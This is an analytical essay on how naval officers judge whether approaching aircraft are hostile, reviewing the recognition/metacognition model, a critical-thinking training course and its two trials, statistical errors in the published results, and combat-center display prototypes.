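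The objection is stronger against the final number alone. Suppose a track's heading is four times as likely from an attacker as from a harmless aircraft, and its slow speed is four times as likely from a harmless one. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, they cancel out and the officer's estimate returns to 5%, the same as that of an officer who has seen no evidence. The first officer has conflicting evidence that he might be able to explain, but the number doesn't show this. He would have to keep the calculation as well as the result, which he could do on paper but hardly in his head while following a dozen tracks.

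The first objection seems to me the strongest of the three.

The objection about specifying everything at the start is harder to answer. The coordinator on the cruiser thought of blind firing only after three other explanations had failed. He could have used Bayes's rule to revise the probability of that hypothesis once he had it, but not to think of it. He could have reserved some probability for "something else", but he could not have said what evidence to expect from an unnamed possibility.

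To plan, an officer needs a concrete picture of what a pilot is doing so that he can anticipate the pilot's next move, but he also needs to know how confident to be in that picture. In the first two rows of the table, the best single picture is of a harmless aircraft, yet a captain might reasonably ready his weapons when the chance that it is hostile is 22% and not when it is 10%. An officer comparing stories can also easily neglect base rates, meaning how often each kind of aircraft turns up. At the time of the Vincennes shootdown, scheduled civilian flights out of Bandar Abbas far outnumbered F-14 patrols, but a story about an attacking F-14 can be coherent and detailed without accounting for that.

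Cohen and colleagues also cite evidence that people, including experts, tend to be overconfident when they estimate probabilities directly. That is a good reason not to ask an officer for a probability before he has looked for ways he could be wrong. But his sense that an explanation is implausible may be just as overconfident, and it is harder to check. If officers gave probabilities, researchers could take all the aircraft rated 20% likely to be hostile and see whether about a fifth of them were.

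The R/M model departs less from decision theory than its developers suggest. They write that critical thinking occurs when its expected benefits outweigh its costs, which is a decision-theoretic principle. The quick test is a rough way of applying that principle without arithmetic. Their practical case is sound, because no TAO could estimate all these probabilities in three minutes. They also claim that decision theory, as people typically apply it, is an inadequate standard of good reasoning. The qualification about typical use matters, because the calculation above handles their own example once it includes the assumption about detection.

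### Whether officers can learn to recognize intent

The R/M model starts with recognition, so critiquing is of limited help if an officer's first impressions are poor. In the 2009 paper *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to establish when an expert's intuition deserves trust. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, while Klein had devised the recognition-primed model and generally admired experts. They expected to disagree but found that they mostly agreed.

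They concluded that skilled intuition requires valid cues, meaning stable relationships between what a person can observe and what happens next, and enough practice with rapid, clear feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could spot a dangerous infection before the blood test was positive, and they had seen enough sick infants to learn the signs. An expert's confidence is a poor substitute for these conditions, because it often reflects how well the information fits together, even when that information is weak.

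Kahneman and Klein list warfare, along with poker, as an environment that can be highly valid and still very uncertain. On their account, there may well be cues to a pilot's intent. It is less certain that a naval officer gets the feedback he would need to learn them. Most approaching aircraft fly away, and the officer seldom finds out what the pilot intended. A pilot who turns back after a warning may have abandoned an attack, or he may have been off course. The officer could count either as a successful deterrence and become more confident without becoming more accurate.

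People can even learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein borrow the example of an early 20th-century physician who believed he could tell which patients were about to develop typhoid. He examined their tongues without washing his hands between patients, which made his predictions come true. Something similar could happen at sea if a ship's aggressive warnings provoked the hostile behavior its officers expected, though none of the nine incidents is described as a case of this.

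Officers may also be skilled at one part of the task and not at another, a pattern that Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. They get quick feedback when they judge what an aircraft is, because its pilot may answer the radio or switch on his transponder, as the pilot of the slow aircraft did. They get far less feedback when they judge what an unfriendly pilot intends. An officer who has watched harmless traffic for years might be very good at recognizing an airliner on its usual route but have had almost no practice at recognizing an attack.

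This gives some support to the quick test. Kahneman and Klein regard noticing that a situation is anomalous as a mark of real expertise, and an officer with long experience of ordinary traffic should notice when a track doesn't fit. But they don't think people are good at telling their sound intuitions from their faulty ones. An officer who has matched a track to the wrong pattern and sees nothing odd about it will answer no to the question about unfamiliarity and act on his mistake.

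A simulator can supply some of the missing feedback, because whoever writes the scenario decides what each pilot intends. Officers can then practice on dozens of ambiguous tracks and learn each time whether the pilot was hostile. But they learn the scenario writer's idea of how an attacker behaves, and the writer has probably seen few real attacks.

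## The critical thinking course for naval officers

Cohen and colleagues used simulated tracks of this kind in the training course they based on the R/M model. They taught it in four segments to classes of five or six officers. In each segment, trainees listened to a short talk, discussed it, and then played the TAO in a scenario that drew on the interview incidents. The instructor gave hints as events unfolded and led a discussion afterward. In a shorter version, trainees practiced on paper instead of on the simulator.

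The developers cut the number of tracks in the simulator practice and made the intent of some remaining tracks harder to judge. This gave trainees time to reason about a single aircraft. It also made the exercises less busy than the baseline runs in DEFTT, so a trainee could do well in the course without showing that he could reason this way in a busy combat center.

In designing the course, Cohen and colleagues assumed that trainees already knew what an attack usually looks like. They taught a modest set of questions that an officer could answer only by drawing on what he knew about ships, aircraft and the countries nearby. They did not drill trainees in more patterns or teach them general methods such as Bayes's rule.

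### STEP and the circling aircraft

The first segment presented critical thinking as a four-step cycle called STEP. The officer builds a Story of what must already have happened, what should be happening now, and what should happen next if his current assessment is true. He Tests the story against what he has observed and tries to explain anything that conflicts with it. He Evaluates the result by asking whether his explanations are too implausible, and if they are, he builds a new story around a different assessment. Meanwhile, he Plans for the possibility that his best story is wrong.

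The instructor illustrated the cycle with a real incident in the Gulf of Sidra, off Libya. An aircraft appeared on an American ship's radar at close range, heading for the ship. Its speed suggested a military plane, and the pilot did not answer a radio warning. After two more miles the aircraft began to circle.

The TAO suspected an attack and built a story to fit. Libya claimed the gulf as its territorial waters, so it had a motive. The pilot had probably taken off from a Libyan base, stayed low, and turned toward the ship to strike before the crew was ready. But the pilot was circling, when an attacker should have kept coming, and he was sending out no radar signals. The TAO explained both facts by supposing that the pilot had come to target the ship and his radar had broken. He admitted that this interpretation "wasn't too good", since a pilot whose radar had failed was unlikely to circle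 in plain view of the ship he meant to attack.

The captain built a different story, in which the aircraft was American, its radio was off or broken, and its pilot was flying the triangular pattern that identified a friendly aircraft returning to the battle group. The track did not look much like a triangle, so the captain had to assume that the pilot was flying it badly. He found this easier to believe than the TAO's story and accepted that the aircraft was probably friendly. He still kept watching it and had the relevant weapons made ready, but it turned out to be friendly.

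### The hostile-intent template

In the second segment, trainees learned to look beyond a track's speed, altitude, range and heading. They used a template with a slot for each part of a complete story about an attack. The questions below come from the course, and the third column gives examples of facts that would make each slot hard to fill.

| Slot | Question for the officer | A fact that is hard to explain |
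|---|---|---|
| Goals | Why would this country want to attack an American ship? | Intelligence has given no hint of an attack |
| Opportunity | Is my ship a logical target, compared with the others within reach? | The aircraft has flown past a command ship that was easier to attack |
| Capability | Is this craft a logical choice, given what else the country has? | A light aircraft is approaching an Aegis cruiser |
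| Localization | How did the attacker find my ship, or how is he trying to? | He is too far away to have detected it |
| Reaching position | How is he avoiding detection and getting quickly to where he can attack? | He is circling in plain view |
| Engagement | How will he carry out the attack once he is in position? | He has not changed altitude as he would need to before launching |

A fact that seems inconsistent with an attack, such as the use of a light aircraft, does not rule one out. The aircraft may be on a suicide mission, or its owners may not want to risk anything more expensive. The officer has to come up with an explanation like these and then check it or judge how plausible it is.

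Two of the reasons the captain of the Sides dismissed the supposed F-14 as a threat fit this template. The F-14's weakness against ships concerns capability, and the aircraft's radar silence concerns localization.

The goals slot could instead have led an officer on the Vincennes to judge Flight 655 hostile. In one practice scenario, Iranian F-4s approach rapidly and most trainees hold their fire. An Iranian boat then shoots at the ship. When similar F-4s approach later, most trainees engage them, although the rules of engagement, read literally, apply in the same way as before. Cohen and colleagues present this as a reasonable use of evidence about motive, and it may well be. But the Vincennes was also fighting Iranian gunboats when Flight 655 took off. A surface fight makes an air attack more likely, but it doesn't make a particular aircraft less likely to be an airliner on its scheduled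 route.

Trainees also practiced on innocent stories. The instructor asked them to suppose that an aircraft was on a search and rescue mission, wrote their suggestions on a whiteboard, and drew arrows from causes to effects. One class decided that the story required something in the water to rescue, no nearby combat that would make a rescue too dangerous, and a suitable aircraft flying a search pattern. The aircraft also should not arrive so soon that the rescue looked staged. This exercise matters because the printed template covers only hostile intent, and an officer who has memorized the parts of an attack but must improvise the parts of a rescue may find the attack easier to imagine.

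### The crystal ball and the circling F-4s

A complete story can still be false, and its author may not notice the assumptions that hold it together. In the third segment, the instructor introduced a devil's advocate exercise called the crystal ball technique:

1. The officer picks an important conclusion, such as a pilot's intent.
2. He imagines that an infallible crystal ball has declared the conclusion wrong, although the observations behind it are true.
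3. He explains how that could be and what the evidence would then mean.
4. If he wants to go further, the crystal ball rejects his explanation too, and he has to find another. He continues until he has a representative set of ways he could be wrong.

The class applied this to an incident in the Strait of Hormuz. An Aegis cruiser was escorting a flagship when two Iranian F-4s took off from an air base. They circled the airfield in widening loops that eventually brought them within weapons range of the cruiser. On a routine patrol they would have flown north or south along the coast. The F-4s kept their search radar on and locked onto the cruiser with fire-control radar each time they pointed at it.

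The captain first thought that this was not an attack. Attackers would "come screaming at me", he said, and these pilots were circling in broad daylight, knowing that the Americans could see them. Yet much of the template fitted. Iran was hostile, the aircraft could carry anti-ship missiles, and the flagship was a tempting target. The continuous use of search radar was also suspicious, because the captain believed that Iran could not maintain its equipment well enough to do this routinely. The pilots had already locked on, so he was allowed to fire.

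The instructor first said that the F-4s were hostile and asked why hostile pilots would circle in daylight. Trainees usually suggested that the pilots meant to fire from a distance. The crystal ball ruled that out, so the class had to find other explanations. The F-4s might be distracting the cruiser from another attack, waiting to join other aircraft, or finding targets for them. Their radar might work better at high altitude, or they might have rudder trouble.

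Then the crystal ball showed that the F-4s were not hostile, so the class now had to explain the radar lock as well as the circling. The pilots might have been testing their radar, signaling to the airfield because their radio had failed, probing the American rules of engagement, or harassing the ships. The captain in the real incident settled on harassment. He did not fire, but he brought the cruiser's internal defenses to a high state of readiness.

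The exercise gave an officer reasons to doubt his assessment and ways to check it. If the F-4s might be a diversion, he could look harder for other aircraft and boats. If the explanation depended on the range of their weapons, he could ask what intelligence knew about those weapons. Trainees could also use the technique to test a plan, by supposing that the ship would carry it out and still fail. They were typically surprised by how many ways a convincing argument could go wrong. Cohen and colleagues observed that after about 30 minutes of practice, trainees began to look for exceptions without the crystal ball.

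### When to think more

The last segment taught the quick test, the R/M model's rule for deciding whether to keep thinking. The instructor explained its three conditions (time, stakes and unfamiliarity) by contrasting the less and more experienced officers in the interviews.

In the Plan step, trainees could gain time as the experienced officers had, by preparing the ship's response and choosing a tripwire, an action by the pilot that would make them fire. They also learned that they could stop reasoning at any point and act on their best current assessment.

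The course gave officers no figure for how long a round of STEP should take. Cohen and colleagues write that the crystal ball exercise needs only a few minutes, but that could have used up all the time Captain Rogers had. An officer in his position could use the technique only if practice had reduced it to a habit of asking one or two pointed questions.

### Does listing contrary reasons reduce overconfidence?

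Cohen and colleagues cited an older laboratory finding in support of the crystal ball. In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) asked volunteers two-choice general-knowledge questions, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. Each volunteer chose an answer and estimated the probability that it was right. A well-calibrated person is right about 70% of the time when he says 70%, but people in such experiments are usually overconfident.

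In the first experiment, volunteers answered some questions in the ordinary way. For other questions, they first wrote down every reason they could think of for and against each answer, and their calibration was markedly better. The overconfidence that remained was mostly in answers they rated at least 90% likely to be right, which is discouraging for a course meant to help officers who feel sure.

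A second experiment tested which kind of reason mattered. After choosing an answer, some volunteers wrote one reason supporting it, some wrote one reason against it, and some wrote one of each. Only the group that wrote just a reason against the answer became significantly better calibrated. That group's task was hard, and the researchers had to exclude 11 of its 66 members because they had written only or mostly supporting reasons.

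These volunteers had answered an advertisement in a student newspaper. They faced no threat, and in the first experiment they had about three minutes per question. It is uncertain whether the effect carries over to professionals, and one study of lawyers is discouraging. In *Insightful or Wishful* (Goodman-Delahunty, 2010), asking lawyers to list reasons why they might not achieve their goals in a case did not improve their calibration.

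Later laboratory results are mixed as well. *Known Unknowns* (Walters, Fernbach and colleagues, 2015) compared the 1980 technique with a new one, in which people list what they don't know that would help them answer. The figures below show overconfidence, which is average confidence minus the percentage of correct answers.

| Experiment | No technique | Reasons for another answer | Missing facts |
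|---|---|---|---|
| Separate groups, four possible answers | 23.5 points | 17.2 points | 15.5 points |
| Same people before and after, two possible answers | 4.5 points (first group), 5.5 points (second group) | 3.4 points | 0.8 points |

The older technique did not reduce overconfidence by a statistically significant amount in either experiment, although it came close in the first. The reduction there came from people choosing better answers, since their confidence hardly changed. Listing missing facts reduced overconfidence significantly in both experiments. However, the difference between the two techniques' effects on overconfidence was not significant in either experiment.

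Psychologists have not abandoned the older technique, and Hu and Simmons (2023) still describe interventions of this kind as successful. Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025) combined 54 randomized trials of debiasing training in educational settings and found a modest average improvement of about a quarter of a standard deviation. That average covers many biases and methods, so it is weak evidence about the crystal ball in particular. It is reasonable to expect a small improvement that may not appear in every group.

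The result for missing facts may support the hostile-intent template more than the crystal ball. An officer who tries to fill the template's localization slot and cannot say how the pilot found his ship has identified a missing fact. Walters and colleagues expected their technique to work only for people who know enough to recognize what is missing, and the template could help by naming the facts to look for. However, nobody in these experiments used such a template.

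### The danger of explaining away

The Test step carries over a risk from the R/M model. An officer who explains away conflicting evidence could become more committed to the premature judgment that the course was supposed to prevent. If he believes he is under attack, he can treat a civilian code as a disguise, radar silence as stealth and a slow approach as a search for the target. When a track seemed too slow or too high for an attack, experienced officers in the interviews similarly supposed that the pilot still needed to find his target.

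The second experiment by Koriat and colleagues gives this worry some support. They had expected people who wrote one reason on each side to become better calibrated, but any improvement was too small to be significant. The contrary reasons often merely qualified the supporting ones or cast doubt on them. The researchers suspected that writing even one supporting reason had been enough to bias the exercise. An officer who notes a conflict and immediately explains it may be biasing his own reasoning in the same way.

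Research on misinformation suggests the same thing. *Debunking*, a meta-analysis covering 6,878 participants, found that corrections worked less well when people had thought of reasons to support the original falsehood. The comparison with a combat center is loose because the participants were given a correction, while an officer usually has to find his own error.

Cohen and colleagues answered the objection by comparing explaining away a conflicting fact to stretching a spring. As the officer explains away more facts, the spring eventually resists and snaps back, and those facts count as conflicts again. Explaining evidence is therefore supposed to show the officer what he has to assume to keep his story. In the Evaluate step he considers these assumptions together, and a large number of unusual and untested ones counts against the story.

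The course's method is better than letting an officer ignore conflicting evidence, but it doesn't tell him when to abandon his assessment. Counting the assumptions he has made to explain the evidence away would not work, even in the course's own example. In the Gulf of Sidra, the tactical action officer (TAO) needed to assume only a broken radar. The captain needed to assume both a broken radio and a badly flown triangle, yet he was right. His assumptions were more believable, and one of the TAO's facts remained odd even if the radar was broken.

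The plausibility of a story's assumptions matters more than their number. Suppose a friendly story requires three independent assumptions, each with a 50% chance of being true, while a hostile story requires one assumption with a 5% chance. The three assumptions have a 12.5% chance of all being true, so if the two intents were equally likely at the start, the friendly story is two and a half times as likely as the hostile one. An officer can't do this calculation during an approach, so he has to rely on his sense of what is plausible. If he is already committed to a story, he may find all the assumptions he adds to preserve it plausible.

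Comparing a story with a rival is a stronger safeguard, because an officer may not notice how far he has stretched one story until he sees another that needs less stretching. But under STEP, he makes a second assessment only after the first seems strained. In the Gulf of Sidra, a second person supplied the rival story. A stricter rule would require every officer, if he had time, to build one innocent story before deciding whether the hostile one was acceptable. This would take longer, but it would not depend on the officer first noticing that something was wrong.

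Even a fair comparison of stories can fail if the evidence is false. Captain Rogers was told that the aircraft had sent a military code, ignored radio warnings and begun to descend toward his ship. Each of these reports would have had to be explained away to support the story that it was an airliner, while the main fact against an F-14 attack was the lack of radar emissions. An officer using STEP might well have chosen the wrong story. The crystal ball would have been more useful if someone had applied it to the reports themselves. An officer who had to explain the military code without assuming the track was an F-14 might have suggested that the code came from another aircraft, which may be what happened.

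Cohen himself later argued that coherence is not enough to justify a set of beliefs. *A Three-Part Theory of Critical Thinking* (Cohen, 2000) gives the example of an Army major who thinks she sees a tank where her map shows a swamp. Either her eyesight or the map could be wrong, and she has to weigh one against the other. Cohen's theory therefore adds a judgment about how reliable each way of forming a belief is under the conditions. Applied to the Vincennes, this would mean asking whether an altitude shouted over a noisy circuit deserved as much trust as the number on a console.

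That question is more precise than asking whether a story has been stretched too far, and an officer can often answer it at a glance. The Evaluate step can prompt an officer to compare two stories when he has time, but it is too vague to serve as a stopping rule under pressure. Two officers with the same evidence could follow it faithfully and disagree about whether to fire.

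## Two trials of the course with serving officers

Cohen and colleagues ran two trials to test whether officers judged tracks better after the course, even without a precise rule for when to stop thinking. Study 1 took place at the Surface Warfare Officers School in Newport, Rhode Island, and Study 2 at the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California. In both, the researchers counted the arguments, conflicts and alternatives that officers wrote down about ambiguous tracks. They also compared the officers' assessments with those of an expert, the retired senior naval officer who had designed the test scenarios.

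### The officers and their training

Study 1 had a control group and more officers, most of whom had combat center experience. Study 2 had longer and more realistic training.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Officers | 60, all Navy | 35 (51% Navy, 29% Army, 14% Marines, 6% Air Force) |
| Had worked in a combat center or a similar post | 92% | 46% |
| Had served as TAO | 32% | 14% |
| Comparison | 40 trained officers with 20 controls | Before training with after |
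| Length of training | 90 minutes | About four hours |
| Practice | Scenarios discussed in class | Four scenarios on the DEFTT simulator |
| Schedule | One eight-hour day | Five two-hour sessions over two weeks |

The officers in each trial had served an average of 9.5 years. They all took one test scenario before the training period and a different one after it.

The controls in Study 1 spent the training period taking psychological tests, listening to a lecture on problem solving, and discussing difficult problems from their own jobs. They seemed to enjoy it, so boredom probably didn't lower their later scores. But they did not work through the practice scenarios. If the trained officers did better afterward, the reason could have been that they spent 90 minutes talking about suspicious aircraft, rather than that they learned STEP. Helsdingen, Van den Bosch and colleagues later used a stricter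 comparison in *The effects of Critical Thinking Instruction on Training Complex Decision Making*, where the control group did the same exercises without the critical thinking instruction.

Cohen and colleagues also don't say how they chose which officers would be controls. With five or six officers to a class, the 20 controls probably came from about four classes, so one unusually able class could have shifted the group's results.

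Study 2 had no control group, which is a more serious weakness. About half its officers came from other services, and the first session had to cover what a combat center and a TAO do. People that new to the task would probably have improved after any four hours of practice on the simulator. They had also seen the same kinds of test question before.

The officers were visibly tired by the final test in Study 1. The control group's day was just as long, so fatigue shouldn't have favored either group, but it may have hidden part of the course's effect.

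### Five questions during a pause

Each test began with a briefing on the political situation and the forces in the area. The officer then followed the scenario on the DEFTT simulator, where voice reports gave the positions of tracks, their possible aircraft types, and the radar signals they were emitting. Apart from his own ship and its escorts, nearly every track was marked unknown and did not answer IFF challenges. Five or six officers followed the same scenario at once, but they could not consult each other.

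The researchers paused each scenario three times. At each pause they named one track, and every officer answered five questions about it in a booklet:

1. What does this track intend, and what supports your assessment?
2. What else might it intend, and how confident are you in each possibility?
3. Choose an assessment you disagree with and defend it.
4. What evidence conflicts with an assessment that the researchers have picked? Defend that assessment anyway.
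5. What would you do now?

The officers learned which track mattered only when the scenario stopped, so they had to follow all of them.

Three of the questions explicitly ask for things the course taught, namely alternatives, conflicting evidence and explanations of the conflict. Cohen and colleagues did this on purpose so that the controls, and the officers who had not yet been trained, would also know what the researchers were looking for. Otherwise, the trained officers could have scored higher simply by supplying it.

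### What the officers wrote

The table gives averages per pause. "Significant" means that a difference this large would turn up less than 5% of the time if training had no effect.

| Measure | Study 1, controls and trained officers | Study 2, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments for the officer's own assessment | 6.5% more with training (not significant) | 5.12 and 6.26 (significant) |
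| Arguments for an assessment he rejected | 8.6% more with training (not significant) | 3.01 and 4.31 (significant) |
| Items of conflicting evidence | 0.9 and 1.4 (significant) | 1.6 and 2.6 (significant) |
| Explanations of conflicting evidence | 0.40 and 0.68 (not significant) | 2.57 and 3.25 (significant) |
| Alternative assessments | 3.3 and 3.6 (not significant) | 2.7 and 3.8 (significant) |
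| Officers with a contingency plan for engaging | 6% and 13% (significant) | Not analyzed |
| Confidence in the preferred assessment over the runner-up | 12.5% higher with training (not significant) | 20% higher (just short of significant) |

The result for conflicting evidence bears most directly on premature commitment. It was significant in both trials, including the one with a control group. In Study 1, trained officers found more conflicting evidence whether or not they agreed with the assessment that the researchers had picked, so they got better at finding facts against their own views as well as other people's. The gain was modest, about half an item per pause, but one contrary fact may be enough to keep an officer from committing too early.

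In Study 2, the officers also drew on a wider range of evidence after training. The share of their arguments about a track's past and present movement, such as its speed or heading, fell from 61% to 51%, and they wrote more about every other part of the hostile-intent template, including the attacker's goals and how he could have found the ship. The expert rated all the arguments without knowing which came from before the training. The average rating was 5.3 out of 10 before training and 5.4 after, so the officers do not seem to have padded their answers with weak points. The alternative assessments they added were not noticeably less plausible either.

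It is harder to say whether the extra explanations are an improvement, because officers may have been explaining away conflicting evidence. The results of Study 2 are mildly reassuring. Officers wrote about 1.6 explanations for each conflict they identified before training and 1.25 afterward, so the number of conflicts they identified rose proportionally more than the number of explanations. But the researchers did not report whether officers who explained a conflict were more or less likely to be right about the track.

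The difference in contingency plans is better evidence than its size suggests, because the last question asked only what the officer would do now, and anyone who included a contingency plan had thought of it himself. Trained officers included one about twice as often as controls. Still, an average of 87% of trained officers wrote no such plan at each pause, although planning for error was one of the four steps they had just learned.

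Cohen and colleagues were pleased that confidence had not fallen, because a course that left officers doubting everything would be dangerous in combat. *Training Critical Thinking Skills for Battlefield Situation Assessment*, by Cohen, Freeman and colleagues, also reports no drop in confidence among Army officers. But the crystal ball technique is meant to reduce overconfidence, and the researchers did not report how well the officers' confidence matched their accuracy, which Koriat and colleagues had done for their volunteers. Training improved accuracy in only half the test scenarios, so if confidence also rose in the other half, the course made officers more overconfident there.

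Most trainees liked the course. In Study 1, 29 of 40 rated it positively and four negatively, and in Study 2, 25 of 35 rated it positively and three negatively. Officers with tactical jobs or experience tended to rate it higher. One said it would "stop me from making assumptions", although the course taught officers to examine their assumptions rather than avoid them.

### Agreement with the expert

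In one of Study 1's two test scenarios, 77% of trained officers agreed with the expert about the track's intent, compared with 43% of controls. In one of Study 2's two scenarios, agreement rose from 60% before training to 81% after it. Training made no difference in the other scenario in each trial.

Cohen and colleagues describe these gains as improvements of 79% and 35%, which are relative increases. The gains were 34 and 21 percentage points, or roughly 17 and 10 when averaged with the scenarios that showed no effect.

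The averages are fairer estimates because the researchers rotated the scenarios. Some groups took scenario A before training and scenario B afterward, while others took them in the opposite order. In Study 2, this meant that different officers took scenario A before and after training. If training raises agreement by 10 points, and the groups that take A last are also 10 points better at the task, scenario A will show a gain of 20 points and scenario B will show none. Study 2's results were very close to this, so half of the 21-point gain could be due to training and half to chance differences between the groups.

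Both studies also had few officers. If the rotation was even, about 20 trained officers and 10 controls took the successful scenario at the end of Study 1, so each control would account for about ten percentage points. In Study 2, the increase was statistically significant only at the first of the three pauses. Two scenarios with three pauses each gave the researchers six chances to find a significant result. If training had no effect and the six comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one result as strong as theirs would be about 19%. That figure is only a rough guide, because the same officers answered at each pause and the comparisons were therefore not independent.

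The training may also have overlapped with the test. In the successful scenario in Study 1, an aircraft approached the ship while a search and rescue operation was apparently under way. The aircraft might have been helping with the rescue or using it as cover for an attack, and the expert favored offering help. If the 90-minute version of the course included its search and rescue exercise, the trained officers had already practiced the innocent explanation that scored well on this test. Their advantage over the controls might have been much smaller if the scenario had involved a lost airliner or a defecting pilot.

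Agreement with the man who wrote the scenario is a reasonable measure of accuracy, since he decided what each pilot intended. But the researchers had adapted the scenarios to call for the skills that the course taught, and they relied on one man's reading of the evidence at each pause. With several experts, they could have checked whether experienced officers agreed on the answers, and might have found that they did not. Johnston and colleagues, who were developing a way to score whole teams in the same simulator, described getting raters to agree as a major challenge.

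Cohen and colleagues treat consensus among the officers as a second measure of accuracy. They measured disagreement with a formula from information theory, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of officers who chose each assessment. The result is zero when everyone agrees and rises as opinions spread. Disagreement was lower with training in both studies. But a group can agree on a wrong answer, as several men on the Vincennes seem to have done. The consensus figures also partly repeat the accuracy result, because disagreement will almost certainly fall when the share of officers choosing the same assessment rises from 60% to 81%.

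### Errors in the printed statistics

Several of the published figures don't agree with each other:

| Result | As printed | Recalculated from the printed data |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in disagreement, Study 2 (0.31 to 0.22) | 41% | 29% |
| Difference in disagreement, Study 1 (1.042 and 0.911) | 14% | 13% |
| Increase in contingency planning, Study 1 (6% and 13%) | 217% | 117% |
| Increase in explanations, Study 1 (0.400 and 0.679) | 70% in the text, 26% in the summary table | 70% |
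| Agreement with the expert, Study 1 (chi-square of 6.337, two degrees of freedom) | p = .013 | p of about .04 |
| Hostile actions, Study 1 (F of 2.635, with 1 and 28 degrees of freedom) | p = .081 | p of about .12 |

Cohen and colleagues got the falls in disagreement wrong because they divided by the lower number, with training, instead of the higher one, without it. In Study 2, they reported a fall of 41% when disagreement before training was actually 41% higher than afterward. For contingency planning, they gave the ratio as if it were the increase, since 13 is 217% of 6 but only 117% more.

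The two figures for explanations may both be correct, because the summary table averages across the test scenarios, and results varied so much between scenarios that two ways of averaging could give very different answers. The difference was not significant in either case, so no conclusion should be drawn from it.

The chi-square matters more because it supports the main accuracy result in Study 1. A p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if training had no effect. With two degrees of freedom, a chi-square of 6.337 gives a p-value of about .04, which is much weaker evidence than the published .013. The misprint could also be in the degrees of freedom. A simple comparison of two groups on whether they agreed with the expert would have only one degree of freedom, giving a p-value of about .012, close to the published value. Both values meet the usual 5% threshold, but .04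 would not after a correction for testing two scenarios and finding an effect in one.

Study 2 also reports the same test statistic (t = 3.807) for two different comparisons, one of arguments for favored assessments and the other of arguments for rejected ones. At least one of the two figures is probably a copying error. None of these mistakes reverses a finding, but the wrong percentages for disagreement and planning are all too high, so the summary table overstates the course's effects.

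### Thinking when asked to

The trials show that trained officers could find conflicting evidence when a booklet asked for it. They are much weaker evidence that the same officers would look for it unprompted. If somebody had stopped the action on the Vincennes and asked the captain's adviser what evidence conflicted with an attack, he might well have checked the altitude on his console. In the real engagement, nobody prompted him and he didn't think to ask. Cohen and colleagues had a sound reason to spell out their questions, but this kept them from observing the habit the course was meant to instill.

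The pauses also removed the time pressure. The trials had at least one measure for each of the four steps of STEP, but none for whether officers used the quick test well, even though the course devoted a whole segment to it.

In the Persian Gulf exercises that Johnston and colleagues describe, the rules of engagement required officers to verify that an approaching aircraft had left its own country's airspace before they warned it. Because the Gulf is narrow, an aircraft could often get close enough to release a weapon before it left that airspace. Less experienced students often mishandled these situations. Pausing the scenario at that moment to give an officer a booklet removes the time pressure, which is the hardest part.

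The officers also could not act to test their ideas. The simulation did not let them turn the ship, send a warning, challenge a track or fire, although they could write down that they wanted to. The trials therefore covered only their reasoning. In the incident with the slow aircraft from Iran, the anti-air warfare coordinator reasoned his way to doubt, but he got his answer by illuminating the aircraft with radar.

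The closest thing to a measure of behavior is therefore what officers said they would do, which only Study 1 analyzed. In the search and rescue scenario, controls were more inclined to send fighters toward the tracks or illuminate them with radar, while trained officers were more inclined to offer help. Cohen and colleagues concluded that the officers' actions had changed along with their assessments, but neither difference was statistically significant, even by the published p-values (.081 for the hostile actions and .077 for the offers of help). Whether less use of radar is an improvement is also debatable, since a radar warning drew a friendly reply from the slow aircraft.

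No one tested the officers again after a delay. In Study 1 the final test came on the same day as the training, and in Study 2 it was the last of five sessions within two weeks. A department head might not face an ambiguous aircraft until months after leaving school, and a habit learned in 90 minutes could easily have faded by then.

### Whether the officers would still fire at an attacker

A course designed after the Vincennes could make a failure like the Stark's more likely. Cohen and colleagues present the two incidents in their introduction as two ways the same kind of decision can go wrong. But they describe only one of their test scenarios, the search and rescue, in which the expert thought officers should help the aircraft. They don't report any test in which a track was really attacking and holding fire would have been a mistake.

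This leaves open whether the trained officers became better at telling attackers from harmless aircraft or just less suspicious of all aircraft. Two courses could each reduce the share of harmless aircraft that officers call hostile from 50% to 20%. Officers might still recognize 90% of attackers after the first course, but only 60% after the second because it made them more trusting in general. Both courses would get the same score on a test that contains only harmless aircraft, although the second would leave many more ships undefended.

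The scenarios in which training made no difference could help settle this. If one of them contained a real attacker, and trained officers recognized it as often as controls did, that would be good evidence that the course had not made them too trusting. Cohen and colleagues report that training changed how officers divided their assessments among hostile, not hostile and unknown, and that the change varied by scenario and pause. They give its direction only for the search and rescue scenario, in which controls were more likely to see a threat.

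An officer who wrongly decides that an attacker is harmless still has some protection if he has planned in advance what would trigger a response. Training doubled the rate of such plans, but only 13% of trained officers wrote one at a given pause, so the improvement would not protect many ships.

A better test would let officers act in a scenario that kept running, and would mix real attackers with harmless traffic. By 1999 the Navy was preparing a trial that met at least the first condition. Johnston and colleagues built a two-and-a-half-hour computer lesson for students at the school in Newport, using material from the course and other research on decision making. They planned to put sixteen teams of six, half of them trained, through four half-hour scenarios set in the Persian Gulf. Raters would record whether and when each team took the required actions.

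However, the trained teams would also practice teamwork, and their CO and TAO would use the program's new displays. If these teams did better, the researchers could not say how much of the improvement came from the critical thinking lesson. In 1998, five teams had used the displays without any training. Their results would help separate the effect of the displays from that of the training as a whole, but would not separate the effects of the critical thinking lesson and the teamwork practice. Four teams had completed the experiment when Johnston and colleagues described the plan in June 1999.

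## Display prototypes for the combat center

The displays in that experiment came from the program's San Diego laboratory, where researchers had approached the same problem through display design instead of training. A display can show an officer evidence against his assessment even if he forgets to look for it. They built a prototype, the decision support system (DSS), for the CO and TAO, tested it with experienced officers, and then revised it as DSS-2.

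### Supporting the decision without making it

Morrison and colleagues wanted the DSS to leave as much of the decision as possible to the officers. It would rearrange the ship's existing data without filtering or heavily processing them, and replace numbers with pictures wherever pictures were quicker to read.

Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, explained the choice by contrasting command displays, which tell the user what to do, with status displays, which show what is known about the situation. They cited research in which people with status displays understood the state of a system more accurately. Someone who receives a command has to infer the reasons for it. An officer whose screen told him to engage a track would still want to review those reasons before giving the order, so the designers thought the screen should show them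 first.

Rummel (1995) collected officers' opinions of earlier versions in *Subjective Evaluation of Human-Computer Interface Options for a Tactical Decision Support System*. According to Hutchins and colleagues, the officers also asked for access to the raw data when they were deciding whether to engage.

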